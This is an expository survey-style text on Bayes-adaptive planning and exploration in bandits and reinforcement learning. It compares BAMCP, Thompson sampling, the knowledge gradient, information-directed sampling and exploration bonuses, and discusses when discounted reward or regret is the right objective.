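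BAMCP and Thompson sampling both start by drawing a possible world from the posterior. A Thompson sampling agent then finds the best policy for that world. BAMCP draws many worlds and chooses an action at each history using the average returns from all the drawn worlds whose simulations reached it, so the simulated agent can't act on knowledge that the real agent wouldn't have.

The earlier one-trial example shows how this works. The safe arm pays 0.6, the new arm has a 10% chance of being good, and γ = 0.9. Out of 1,000 simulations that begin with the new arm, about 100 draw a good world and reach the history "tried it, got 1", after which the new arm pays every time and the return from the start is 10. The other 900 or so reach "tried it, got 0", where the search learns to switch to the safe arm, for a return of 5.4. The average is 5.86, which matches the exact calculation.

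The simulated worlds that reach a point in the tree follow the correct posterior for that history, even though the planner never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. Of the worlds drawn at the top, 10% were good, and all those that reached "got 1" were good, as the posterior requires. The same happens with a continuous belief, as for the untried advertisement, whose sale probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A world with sale probability θ reaches "one sale" with probability θ, so the sale probabilities of the worlds found there have a density proportional to θ and a mean of 2/3, which matches Bayes' rule.

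Guez and colleagues prove this for every history by induction. If the worlds that reach h follow the posterior given h, then the worlds that go on to has′ are distributed in proportion to that posterior times $P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$, which by Bayes' rule is the posterior given has′. The proof requires actions to be chosen without access to θ. If the simulated agent could see θ and tried the new arm only in good worlds, every simulation of the new arm would give a reward of 1, and the planner would estimate that the arm always does. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which applies the search to learning from a fixed dataset, relies on the same lemma.

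Drawing only at the top of the search tree can save a lot of computation. For 60,000 simulations of 100 steps each, a planner that updated its beliefs at every simulated step would apply Bayes' rule up to six million times, whereas BAMCP needs 60,000 draws from a single posterior. The saving is small for simple beliefs, where an update means adding 1 to a count, but when each update requires a long calculation, planning may be impossible without it.

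Sampling only the parts of the world that a simulation visits reduces computation further. It made the search 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states, and it allowed Guez and colleagues to plan on an infinite grid, where a complete sample would contain infinitely many numbers.

Information has value in a plan only if the planner updates its posterior during the simulation. A planner that used the posterior's mean for every probability and never updated it would simulate the untried advertisement with a sale probability of 1/2 on every showing, whatever the earlier simulated showings brought. No simulated result could change a later choice, so the planner would be myopic.

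### What the guarantee covers

With enough simulations, the averages at the top of the tree converge to the Bayes-optimal values, apart from a small error from cutting simulations short. Guez and colleagues state this for a suitable constant c, such as one larger than the biggest possible reward times the effective horizon. That product is 20 when the biggest reward is 1 and γ = 0.95. Their experiments used c = 3.

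BAMCP's stated speed of convergence comes from a 2006 analysis by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who invented the tree search that BAMCP adapts. Shah and Xie (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the analysis doesn't fully prove that the averages settle down quickly enough for a bonus containing a logarithm, as in the formula above. They proved the result for a bonus that grows like a power of the number of visits instead. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the original analysis assumed an independence that doesn't hold, and the repair covered only deterministic worlds until a 2025 paper extended it to random ones. BAMCP needs that extension because an agent that is unsure of the world can't predict the next state, even if the world is deterministic.

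Convergence in the limit does not depend on the disputed step. The bonus of a neglected action grows without bound, so the search tries every action at every reachable history infinitely often. At the bottom of the tree, the averages converge to the right values by the law of large numbers. One level up, the search then takes inferior actions in a share of simulations that tends to zero, so the averages there also converge to the right values. The same argument applies at each level up to the root.

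This argument doesn't show how many simulations are enough. Guez and colleagues concede that the search can go wrong for a long time when the best plan must first pass through a stretch of low rewards.

They also checked the planner against the Gittins index, at γ = 0.95, on a choice between a safe arm with reward 0.5 and an uncertain arm with reward 1 or 0. The planner was slow to find the right action only when the two arms were almost equally good. For example, after 16 successes and 18 failures from a uniform prior, the uncertain arm's index is 0.5044, so the agent should play it. Doing so is worth 10.088, and playing the safe arm once before returning to the uncertain one is worth 10.084. The planner often gets this choice wrong, but it loses less than 0.005.

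### Eating mushrooms

In 2014 the same three researchers tested BAMCP on discounted contextual problems, in the paper that also contains the corridor and the loop of gambles. The first problem uses a public dataset that describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 attributes, such as colour and odour, and labels each one edible or poisonous. The agent sees the attributes of a randomly chosen mushroom and either eats it or skips it. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for skipping. The agent finds out whether a mushroom was edible only by eating it, and eating takes an extra step.

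In the dataset, 51.8% of the mushrooms are edible, so eating one at random loses an average of 0.482 × 15 − 0.518 × 5, or about 4.6. Ignoring what the agent learns, eating has a positive expected reward only when the probability p that the mushroom is edible is above 75%, where 5p equals 15(1−p).

At γ = 0.97, an agent that learns by eating mushrooms at random loses more than it can earn back. Ten random meals at the start lose about 36. An agent that already knew which mushrooms were edible would have a return of about 57, but after those ten meals, discounting reduces the same return to 54% of its original value. So even if the meals taught the agent everything, it could then earn at most about 31.

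A useful model therefore has to generalise from very few meals. The agent's model assumes that mushrooms come in an unknown number of kinds, each with its own typical attributes and chance of being edible. Mushrooms are assigned to kinds by a Chinese restaurant process, in which, after n mushrooms, the next one belongs to a kind that has appeared k times with probability k/(n+κ), and to a new kind with probability κ/(n+κ). The agent doesn't know κ or which kinds exist, and infers both as it goes.

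The agent also learns from the mushrooms it skips, because their attributes reveal which kinds are common. It can then wait to eat until it finds a common kind, because eating one mushroom of that kind helps it judge many later ones. Most contextual bandit methods don't use this information.

Under the model's prior, a mushroom of a new kind has a 50% chance of being edible, so eating it loses 5 on average. If it turns out to be edible, the chance for the next one of that kind rises to 75%, which is exactly the break-even point. A planner that looked only one meal past the first would find no gain to offset the expected loss, and would never eat. The gain appears after two good meals, when the chance is 83% and the next meal is worth 1.7 on average.

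Suppose every mushroom belonged to the same kind, and the agent ate until the first poisonous one, then stopped for good. This plan has an expected discounted return of about 4.5, compared with 0 for never eating. If the kind makes up only part of the stream, the good meals are further apart, and the plan stops being worthwhile when the kind's share falls below about a third. This is the recurrence effect from the previous section, except that the agent must now plan several recurrences ahead.

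The experiment averaged results over 50 runs of 150 steps each. The agent started with 0, 5 or 15 labelled mushrooms. With none, BAMCP earned a positive return, even though real mushrooms don't follow the model. Thompson sampling with the same model earned less. It improved a lot when it started with labelled examples, but still earned less than BAMCP with the same examples.

Thompson sampling does badly here for the same reason as in the single gamble discussed earlier. The agent eats with a probability equal to its belief that the mushroom is edible, so at a belief of 70% it eats 70% of the time, even though eating then loses 1 on average. It eats the first mushroom with probability one half. A version that keeps each sampled world for 33 steps, the effective horizon, did even worse because it reacts more slowly to a poisoning.

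The researchers also tried a simpler model, Bayesian logistic regression, which predicts edibility from a weighted sum of the attributes and does not group items into kinds. They combined it with Thompson sampling and a UCB rule. Neither combination did better than break even with any amount of free data, and Thompson sampling did worse than it had with the clustering model. The UCB rule does well over long runs on large datasets, but the researchers say it was too optimistic for a discounted objective in this experiment.

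In the experiment, a better model improved Thompson sampling, and planning outperformed Thompson sampling when both used that model, but only the second improvement is evidence for looking ahead.

### Contexts that share little

The second set of experiments used artificial data drawn from the clustering model to test how a planner performs when its beliefs are right. The mushroom task can't test this because no one knows the process that produced its data.

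Each context shows the agent three cues and offers three arms. The agent may pull any arm it hasn't yet pulled in that context, or leave for the next context. Each arm pays 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10. Before the agent has any evidence, the five payoffs are equally likely, so a pull has an expected reward of −0.8. A myopic agent therefore leaves every context at once and has a return of 0. The discount factor was 0.96, each run lasted 120 steps, and the results are averages over 200 runs. BAMCP used 60,000 simulations per decision.

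κ ranged from 0.1 to 10 in the experiments. The probability that a later context is of the same kind as the first is 1/(1+κ), which falls from 91% to 9% over this range. When κ is small, what the agent learns in one context usually applies to the next. When κ is very large, every context is new and nothing carries over, so the Bayes-optimal policy is to leave every time.

In a wholly new context, a Thompson sampling agent still draws a possible payoff for each arm. A draw is positive with probability 2/5, so the chance that at least one of three is positive is

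$$1-\left(\tfrac35\right)^3=0.784 .$$

The agent therefore gambles in 78% of wholly new contexts. If it finds a positive draw, it pulls that arm, and it may go on to the others in the same way. If every context were new, its return would be about −12, compared with 0 for leaving. The error is the same as with the mushrooms, but three arms give it more chances to draw a world in which gambling pays off.

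BAMCP's behaviour depended on how much the contexts shared. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the agent pulls an arm once, then pulls it again in later contexts of the same kind only if it gave a reward of 5 or 2. Under the model's prior, the expected reward of the next pull is 2.1 after a 5, 0.6 after a 2, and negative after any other outcome. Averaged over the possible first rewards, this strategy has an expected reward of 0.54 at each later context of that kind.

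| Chance that a later context is of the same kind | Expected loss on the first pull | Expected discounted gain later |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (κ near 0) | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 9% (κ = 10) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The second row assumes that the agent can always tell which kind a context belongs to. The agent actually has only three noisy cues, so the real gain shrinks to little or nothing.

The experimental results fit this pattern. With small κ, BAMCP took the risk and earned a positive return. As κ rose, it left more contexts without trying any arm, and its return fell towards 0. Thompson sampling had poor returns throughout, with the worst when there were many kinds.

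When the agent had to infer κ, it left more contexts untried and earned slightly less reward than when it knew κ. Lowering γ from 0.96 to 0.95, which shortens the effective horizon from 25 steps to 20, also made it leave more contexts untried. A planner responds to the discount factor without extra tuning because it uses γ to compute every simulated return.

The same pattern held when each context was a small decision problem, loosely based on drilling for oil. At each site the agent could either move on or choose one of two ways to prepare the ground and then one of two ways to extract, which led to a profit of 1 or a loss of 1.5. Thompson sampling was again less likely to skip sites.

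### How far the evidence goes

These experiments support the claim that planning over beliefs can beat Thompson sampling by a useful margin under discounting, when trials risk large losses and contexts share structure, but the evidence is narrow. The only real data are one small mushroom dataset, for which the researchers set the rewards themselves. The synthetic tasks come from the same model that the planner assumes, which favours methods that use the model fully. Both the mushroom and synthetic tasks have large losses and let the agent decline without loss, and optimism is most harmful under these conditions.

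The comparison also leaves out a myopic agent with the clustering model. That agent would earn 0 in the mushroom task without any free examples, so BAMCP's positive return there is a gain from exploring, but a myopic agent might do quite well with 15 free examples. The comparison omits the index for a single uncertain arm with a context and the approximate policy of looking a few trials ahead, either of which would have been a closer competitor than Thompson sampling.

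Computation is a serious limit. One 120-step run of the synthetic task takes about seven million simulations, so 200 runs at one value of κ take about 1.4 billion. The clustering model's posterior has no simple formula, so the planner must also run a sampling procedure between simulations to produce each new world. In *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, Guez, Heess and colleagues later shared value estimates between similar beliefs, so that the search doesn't have to learn about each history from scratch.

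On standard test problems, where actions change the state of the world, the gains vary in size. In 2012, Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with several other Bayesian methods on two small grids, a maze and a pair of loops, allowing between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per decision. BAMCP had the highest score on all four. Its lead was tiny on the loops (387.6 against 386) and large on the maze (965, against 818 for the best earlier result). To match earlier work, they scored the methods on total undiscounted reward, although the planner was maximising discounted reward.

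Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, objected to tests of this kind. The researcher picks a few fixed problems, knows the hidden answer to each, and has an incentive to fit the method to them. Castronovo and colleagues instead drew many problems at random from a known distribution and measured the average discounted return. These are the scores when every method had that same distribution as its prior:

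| Method | Chain | Double loop | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 31.1 | 2.79 | 0.22 |
| Act on the current best model, with occasional random actions | 40.6 | 3.05 | 6.90 |
| BAMCP | 35.6 | 3.11 | 6.43 |
| Simple formula chosen in advance | 42.5 | 3.10 | 7.03 |

The method in the last row tests many short formulas on problems drawn from the prior and keeps the one that does best. BAMCP came first only on the double loop, by a margin well within the sampling error. On the chain and the grid it did worse than the second method, which worked best with no random actions, always choosing the action that looked best under the current model.

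With an accurate prior, no policy can have a higher average discounted return than the Bayes-optimal one. BAMCP's deficit on the chain therefore arises because its search doesn't get close to the optimum, not because the objective is at fault. Castronovo and colleagues tried up to 25,000 new tree nodes per decision, but BAMCP's best score on the chain came with 2,500, so a moderate increase in computing time didn't close the gap. They caution that they compared particular implementations, and another version of the same algorithm might do better.

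A planner's performance also depends on its prior. On the infinite grid, where the chance of a reward depends on hidden properties of each row and column, Guez and colleagues gave BAMCP a prior with rows and columns swapped, and it earned less. Castronovo and colleagues replaced the accurate prior with a uniform one, and BAMCP's score on their grid fell from 6.43 to 0.51. The other methods' scores also fell steeply, so a poor prior hurts learning in general. In the mushroom task, the clustering model was wrong but still useful because real mushrooms do fall into groups.

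The 2014 paper leaves open which problems justify this much computation. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) approaches this question by examining what makes planning hard. It attributes the size of the planning problem to the number of different states of knowledge the agent can be in, and defines an "information horizon" that measures how hard it is to identify the true world. Merging similar states of knowledge shortens this horizon, but the resulting policy is only nearly Bayes-optimal.

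## How close do cheaper methods come to the optimum?

On problems small enough to solve exactly, the best of the methods that need less computation come close to the optimum, but some popular ones have flaws that increasing γ does not fix. A fair comparison uses the same prior and γ for every method and scores them all by discounted return. Weighting all steps equally instead can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example with a coin and a safe arm. Many published comparisons violate at least one of these conditions.

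### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient is a rule that values one more observation and ignores anything the agent might learn after it. It scores each arm as if the agent would play it once, then pick whichever arm looks best and keep it for ever. Write $m_b$ for the expected payoff of arm b now, and $m_b'$ for its expected payoff after one more result from arm a. The agent plays the arm with the highest value of

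$$m_a+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b m_b'\big]-\max_b m_b\Big).$$

The shopkeeper followed this reasoning when she tried advertisement B once and kept it only if it sold, which was worthwhile at any γ above 2/3. The rule also works with correlated arms, because one result can change several of the $m_b'$. *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems* reports experiments with Gaussian rewards in which the rule performed about as well as the best known approximation to the optimal policy on the classic bandit problem, and beat many other rules when arms were correlated.

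The rule fails when a single observation cannot change the decision. Suppose a safe advertisement sells to 70% of customers and a new one has a uniform prior. One sale would raise the new advertisement's expected payoff only to 0.67, so the bracket is zero and the agent never tries it, however patient it is. The optimal policy would try it, because its Gittins index is 0.703 at γ = 0.9 and 0.870 at γ = 0.99, both above 0.7.

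With Gaussian rewards the bracket is never exactly zero, but it can be far too small. In the earlier example, a safe arm pays 1 and the belief about an uncertain arm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a noise variance of 10 and γ = 0.99. The uncertain arm's index is 1.12, which is more than the safe arm pays, so the agent should try it. The knowledge gradient adds only 0.004 to the uncertain arm's expected payoff of 0, so it chooses the safe arm. It would choose the uncertain arm only if γ were above about 0.99996.

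The rule can even pick an arm that has a lower expected payoff and less left to learn about it. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) proves that this can happen whenever rewards have a lower limit. For example, suppose advertisement A has had no sales in 8 showings and B has had one in 20, again with uniform priors. A has the higher expected payoff (0.100 against 0.091), and there is more left to learn about it. But a failure would lower A's expected payoff only to 0.091, level with B's, so another showing of A cannot improve the next choice. A sale for B would raise its expected payoff to 0.130, above A's. The knowledge gradient therefore shows B for any γ above about 0.77.

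Looking two or three observations ahead helps, but the agent can still get stuck with the wrong choice. Francetich and Kreps (2019) point out in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that for any fixed number of lookahead steps, some priors lead to this no matter how close γ is to 1.

### Information per unit of regret

An agent using information-directed sampling sets its probabilities of playing each arm so as to minimise the information ratio described earlier, the squared expected shortfall per bit learned. The original version has no discount factor. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, added one and compared the result with the exact optimum. Their agent minimises

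$$\frac{\Delta^{1/\alpha}}{I^{\,1/\alpha-1}},\qquad I=(1-\gamma)\,H+\gamma\times(\text{expected fall in }H).$$

Here Δ is the expected shortfall on this step, and H is the entropy of the agent's belief, which measures its uncertainty. At γ = 0, I is the same for every arm and the rule becomes greedy. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1, where α = 1/2 gives the usual squared ratio and α = 1 gives the greedy rule. As α approaches 0, the agent minimises the plain ratio Δ/I.

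The tests use two coins and two possible worlds. In the symmetric case, one coin wins with probability θ and the other with probability 1−θ, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Tossing either coin is equally informative, so the denominator is the same for both and the rule is greedy for every α. The greedy policy is optimal in this case. As γ approaches 1, its regret levels off at 1/(2(2θ−1)), which is 1.25 for coins that win 70% and 30% of the time, and 5 for coins that win 55% and 45% of the time.

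In the other case one coin is fair, and the second wins with probability θ or 1−θ. Tossing the fair coin teaches the agent nothing, so with θ = 0.7 this is the earlier example of a coin and a safe arm. The optimal regret grows like the logarithm of 1/(1−γ), from 0.47 at γ = 0.9 to 1.24 at 0.99, 1.99 at 0.999 and 2.70 at 0.9999. Regret under the rule with α near 0 grows at the same logarithmic rate.

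At γ = 0.99, the rules discussed so far behave as follows on this problem:

| Rule | When the agent stops tossing the uncertain coin | Discounted regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Four losses behind | 1.24 |
| Information-directed, α near 0 | Three behind | 1.44 |
| Information-directed, α = 1/2 | Tosses 57% of the time at one behind, 3% at two, never at three | 1.75 |
| Thompson sampling | Never stops completely | 1.91 |
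| Knowledge gradient | One behind | 4.42 |

The knowledge gradient does as badly as the myopic rule. When a coin has one more loss than wins, another win would only bring it level with the safe arm, so the knowledge gradient assigns no value to another flip. It abandons 43% of good coins at every γ.

Hirling and colleagues found that both information-directed versions are too greedy when one coin is fair. When both coins are biased but by different amounts, α = 1/2 is still usually too greedy. With α near 0, the agent explores too little when the biases are small and too much when they are large. It does worst when one coin is almost certain to reveal the true world and the other wins 60% to 70% of the time, where α = 1/2 does better. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 shrinks the range of coins for which α near 0 is close to optimal.

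They attribute the mismatch to the ratio, which covers only one step, while the optimal policy accounts for the whole future. The best α therefore depends on the coins and on γ, and they leave open how to predict it. These are also nearly the simplest bandit problems, with two hidden worlds and known odds in each.

### Choosing a set of tools

Francetich and Kreps tested a wider range of rules on a problem too large to solve. Each day the agent picks any subset of four tools, pays rent on each, and earns the value of the best one. It sees the values of only the tools it rented. A tool is worth about 15 on a day when it is useful and about 1 otherwise. Each subset is an arm, and subsets share tools, so the arms are not independent and the Gittins index doesn't apply.

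In one version, exactly one tool is useful each day. Two of the four tools are each useful 40% of the time and the other two 10% each, and the agent must learn which two are better. In the second version, the tools are independent, so the agent learns about a tool only by renting it. Combining the two versions with rents of 2 and 3 and discount factors of 0.9, 0.96 and 0.99 gives twelve scenarios. Each had 10,000 runs, with the truth drawn from the agent's own prior, and the score was the discounted return. This meets all the conditions for a fair comparison, but it replaces the exact optimum with an unattainable benchmark, an agent that sees every tool's value every day without paying.

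The knowledge gradient came first or second among the feasible rules in all twelve scenarios. The myopic rule was its main competitor when rents were low. With a rent of 2 in the first version, renting all four tools is the best immediate choice for 90% of possible beliefs, so the myopic agent learns about every tool without giving up immediate reward. At γ = 0.99, the myopic rule scored 8.129 per step and the knowledge gradient scored 8.126. With a rent of 3, the myopic agent learned less and scored 5.76, against 6.01 for the knowledge gradient.

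Thompson sampling and a Bayesian UCB rule found the best set of tools in most runs, but they gave up a lot of reward early on, and their scores at γ = 0.9 and 0.96 were mediocre or worse. Both choose a set that would be best in some possible world, regardless of how it would do in the others. Francetich and Kreps changed the UCB rule so that the agent rents the set with the highest expected reward today among those that are best in some plausible world. The new rule beat Thompson sampling in every scenario and the original UCB rule in eleven of the twelve.

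Methods that were more likely to learn the truth did not always earn a higher return in these tests. In the second version with a rent of 2, when three of the four tools were good, the knowledge gradient had settled on the best set by step 450 in only 46% of runs, yet it scored near the top. A rule that rents all four tools with probability 1/(t+1) at step t is certain to learn the truth eventually, but it did worse than the myopic rule in all twelve scenarios.

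The knowledge gradient was also the slowest rule. For the second version at γ = 0.99, 10,000 runs took a little over 48 hours with the knowledge gradient and about 7 hours without it. Because the prior was correct by construction, the tests don't show how well these rules perform with a bad one. Francetich and Kreps expect simple rules without a prior to be more robust in that case.

### Bonuses for rarely tried actions

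An agent can also plan as if its current average beliefs were correct, adding a bonus to the reward of actions it has seldom tried. It then plans with known probabilities, which takes far less computation than planning over future beliefs. The agent's behaviour depends on how fast the bonus shrinks as it tries an action more often.

*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) uses a bonus that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of past trials plus the imaginary trials in the prior. The bonus in UCB-style methods shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. Kolter and Ng prove that with high probability their agent performs almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

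The coin and the safe arm show why the Bayesian exploration bonus shrinks as 1/n. If an agent adds a bonus of β/n to the coin's average payoff after n tosses, it prefers the coin to a safe 0.5 until losses exceed wins by more than 2β. The optimal discounting policy also quits once losses exceed wins by a fixed number. More generally, the gap between the Gittins index and the expected payoff shrinks at about the same 1/n rate once an arm is well tested. In the Gaussian example with a noise variance of 1 and γ = 0.99, this gap is 0.055 after 100 plays and 0.006 after 1,000.

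Chance errors in an action's average reward shrink only like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried, so a bonus of β/n soon becomes too small to cover them. Suppose an agent with β = 2 can either toss a coin that pays 1 with probability 51% and 0 otherwise, or take a sure 0.5. The agent stops tossing if losses ever exceed wins by five, which happens with probability (49/51)⁵, or 82%. It then never tosses the coin again, because neither the average nor the bonus changes. With γ = 0.99, its policy is worth 1 less than the best one at every later step.

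That rules out a PAC-MDP guarantee (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"), which requires that in every possible world, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best on all but a limited number of steps. If ε is below 1, this agent has an 82% chance of falling more than ε short of the best on infinitely many steps. A larger β doesn't solve this, since the probability goes back up if the coin's edge is smaller.

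A bonus of 2/√n lets the agent tolerate a deficit that grows with the number of tosses, so it drops the 51% coin in well under 1% of cases. But if the coin wins only 49% of the time, the agent needs about 40,000 tosses to give up on it, compared with 250 on average for the 1/n bonus. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of only 100 steps. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (2009) calls the exploration of PAC-MDP methods extremely cautious, and *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) relaxes the PAC-MDP conditions because practical users need acceptable behaviour soon.

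Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, kept the slower rate and changed how the bonus enters. Their agent plans with the reward

$$(1-P)\,\hat r+P\,\mathcal{E},\qquad P=\mathcal{E}/\mathcal{E}_{\max},$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the agent's uncertainty about the action. When uncertainty is high, the agent largely ignores the unreliable estimate instead of adding a bonus to it. For a broad class of priors whose uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, they prove nearly the best possible bounds on regret and on the number of poor steps.

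These bounds use γ in the value of each policy, but they count a poor step equally whether it comes first or ten-thousandth. For 5 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.97 and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum value, the main term allows about 33,000 poor steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the effective horizon is 33 steps. Even this guarantee fails if the prior is confidently wrong. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which such a prior makes the agent repeatedly commit to the worse arm.

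On a standard five-state chain, their method collected an average total reward of 3,473 in 1,000 steps, against 3,462 for a plain 1/√n bonus, 3,430 for the 1/n bonus, 3,158 for Thompson sampling and 3,078 for planning with no bonus. The first three scores differ little. The comparison uses total rather than discounted reward and leaves out tree-search planners such as BAMCP, so it is only weak evidence of how close these methods come to the discounted optimum.

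### Planners that learn a value function

Guez and colleagues' 2014 version of BAMCP shares value estimates between similar beliefs by replacing the search tree with a function that estimates a belief's value. They draw at most a few dozen possible worlds from the posterior, weight each by how well it predicts the simulated history, and feed the weights into the function.

They tested the new planner on a choice between an uncertain arm and a safe one paying 0.2 at γ = 0.99, where the Gittins index gives the right answer. With each mistake weighted by the gap between the index and 0.2, the planner reached a low error with far fewer simulations than BAMCP. On a navigation task scored by discounted return, it could also plan further ahead than BAMCP, which was very efficient over short planning horizons but struggled with long ones.

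In the ordinary version of a task where the agent must swing up and balance a pendulum, planning over beliefs brought little advantage over more myopic exploration. In a harder version, balancing was equally likely to be rewarded or penalised, and the agent had to plan ahead to find out which. The new planner balanced the pendulum in more than 80% of runs, BAMCP in about 35%, and Thompson sampling in almost none. The researchers designed this version to require long-range planning, and they measured success at balancing, which is only a rough proxy for return.

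de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, go further and learn the belief as well. A neural network trains on many sample tasks, which take the place of an explicit prior, and learns to compress a history into an approximate belief. Before acting, the agent simulates a set of possible futures in parallel, keeps copying the promising ones and dropping the rest, and uses the outcome both to choose an action and to train the network.

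They tested the agent on finding the maximum of an unknown function and on a grid with a hidden goal, over 30 training runs each. On the grid, looking four steps ahead with 32 simulated futures worked much better than looking one step ahead with 8. On the function task, more simulated futures made the agent slightly worse, possibly because the noise from using fewer had helped it explore. Performance levelled off early and then declined a little. The only baseline, a network trained without planning, failed to learn, perhaps because of poor tuning. The experiments show that the agent adapts to new tasks, but they don't measure how far it remains from the Bayes-optimal policy.

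### Tuning a simple schedule

A much cruder approach is to give a fraction of users a random option and everyone else the option that currently looks best. The designer must then decide how that fraction should change over time. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, McInerney and two colleagues from Netflix, 2025) considers recommending new items to users who arrive in batches, where the system learns only between batches.

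With a Gaussian prior and a linear reward model, it is possible to calculate how far the posterior is likely to move for any planned amount of random exploration. The expected regret of a whole schedule is then a smooth function of the exploration fractions, so it can be minimised by gradient descent. The adaptive version repeats this optimisation after each batch.

The simulations used two film-rating datasets, with 5, 10 or 15 new items, 500 or 5,000 users, and three arrival patterns. The adaptive schedule had lower regret than batched Thompson sampling in all 36 combinations. With 10 items and 5,000 users in equal batches, its average regret was 0.115 against 0.312 for Thompson sampling on one dataset, and 0.061 against 0.111 on the other. Some margins were tiny. In one case the adaptive schedule's regret was 0.286 against 0.290 for Thompson sampling, and a schedule fixed in advance did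 worse than both, at 0.328.

The simplest schedule, random for the first batch and greedy afterwards, was often nearly as good. It failed when the first batch held only 2% of the users, too few to learn from. Thompson sampling was weak here partly because it ignores how much time is left. Che and McInerney report that the gap closes over longer horizons with equal batches.

This comparison used the same simple, inaccurate prior for the schedule and Thompson sampling, but it weighted every user equally and had a known last batch. It therefore supports planning for a short horizon but doesn't measure performance under discounting. The method would need little change to handle discounting, since it can optimise any smooth function of the posterior, including one that gives later batches less weight. The experiments did not test this, and the schedules still choose exploratory items at random,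 so the agent can't concentrate its trials on the uncertain items where they are most likely to be useful.

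## When is discounted reward the right objective, and when is regret?

Discounted reward is the right objective when later steps actually count for less, or when what the agent learns will soon stop being useful. Regret over equally weighted steps suits problems where neither is true. Regret guarantees also help when there is no credible prior or discount factor.

### Where a discount factor comes from

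A shop can invest money it earns today, so a sale today is worth more than the same sale next year. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists this as one source of discounting, with (1−γ)/γ as the interest rate per step. At γ = 0.97 that rate is 3.1%. Money earning 5% a year takes about seven and a half months to grow by that much, so interest can't justify γ = 0.97 for a shopkeeper who sees a customer every minute.

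The process may also end without warning. Suppose it ends with probability 1−γ after each step, whatever the agent does, and let N be the number of steps it lasts. It reaches step t with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected plain total of the rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr(N>t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\mathbb{E}[G].$$

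An agent that weights every step equally, in a game whose random length is geometrically distributed, maximises exactly the discounted return. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) uses this equivalence for a decision maker with a random lifetime whose payoffs are healthy days or offspring. The equivalence requires the ending to be independent of the agent's choices, so it fails for a recommendation service whose readers leave sooner after a run of irrelevant papers.

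For long-lived equipment, this reading gives a γ very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with hourly decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives γ = 0.999998 and an effective horizon of about 56 years.

Discounted reward can also be the right objective when information goes out of date but rewards continue. Suppose that after each customer, with probability 1−γ, the whole market changes. The shopkeeper notices, and the new sale probabilities are a fresh draw from the same prior. Each stretch between changes is then a new copy of the same game, lasting 1/(1−γ) customers and earning E[G] on average, so the long-run average reward per customer is (1−γ)E[G]. A shopkeeper who cares equally about all her customers should therefore still follow the discounted policy, because what she learns is useful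 only until the next change. If the market changes without her noticing, or only some advertisements change, she faces a restless bandit instead.

### Where late steps count as much

A website that shows an offer to exactly 10,000 visitors in one afternoon has none of these reasons to discount. Interest over an afternoon is negligible, the end is known, and tastes won't change before evening. With γ = 0.97, the reward from the hundredth visitor would count for about a twentieth of the same reward from the first, although both are worth the same to the website.

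Berry (2025) argues in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* that treating a patient well during a trial matters as much as treating one well afterwards. On that view, how much a trial should explore depends on the "patient horizon", the number of people who will ever need the treatment. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, while Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 newborns a year there, so a trial for coronary artery disease should explore far more.

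Berry rejects discounting between patients but keeps the prior. With two treatments, uniform priors and 100 patients of equal weight, the optimal Bayesian policy cures 64.9% of patients on average. Choosing at random would cure 50%, and always giving the better treatment would cure 66.7%. Berry adds that the size of the patient population is usually unknown and needs its own probability distribution. If that distribution is geometric, the objective is equivalent to discounted reward.

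### What each objective offers

An agent maximising discounted reward can calculate what information is worth, and so can tell when exploring is not worthwhile, as at γ = 0.9 in the earlier one-trial example. The calculation also uses what the agent already knows. A shop with records of a thousand past advertisements can put them into its prior, whereas an algorithm that starts from nothing has to learn the same things again through new trials. Berry notes that no strategy is best for all success rates and all population sizes. Any ranking of strategies therefore has to weight the possible cases, and a prior makes the weights explicit.

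Regret analysis is more useful to someone who can't write down those weights. A company that sells one algorithm to thousands of shops has no single prior or γ that fits them all, but it can promise each shop that regret will grow only slowly. An algorithm with such a guarantee also recovers from misleading early data, whereas a discounting agent may permanently abandon a good option, as in the earlier coin example.

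### What a wrong γ costs

In the one-trial example, where the safe arm pays 0.6, trying the new arm has an expected discounted regret of 0.54 at every γ, while never trying it has an expected discounted regret of 0.04/(1−γ). Wrongly exploring at γ = 0.9 therefore raises expected regret from 0.40 to 0.54, and wrongly declining to explore at γ = 0.99 raises it from 0.54 to 4.00.

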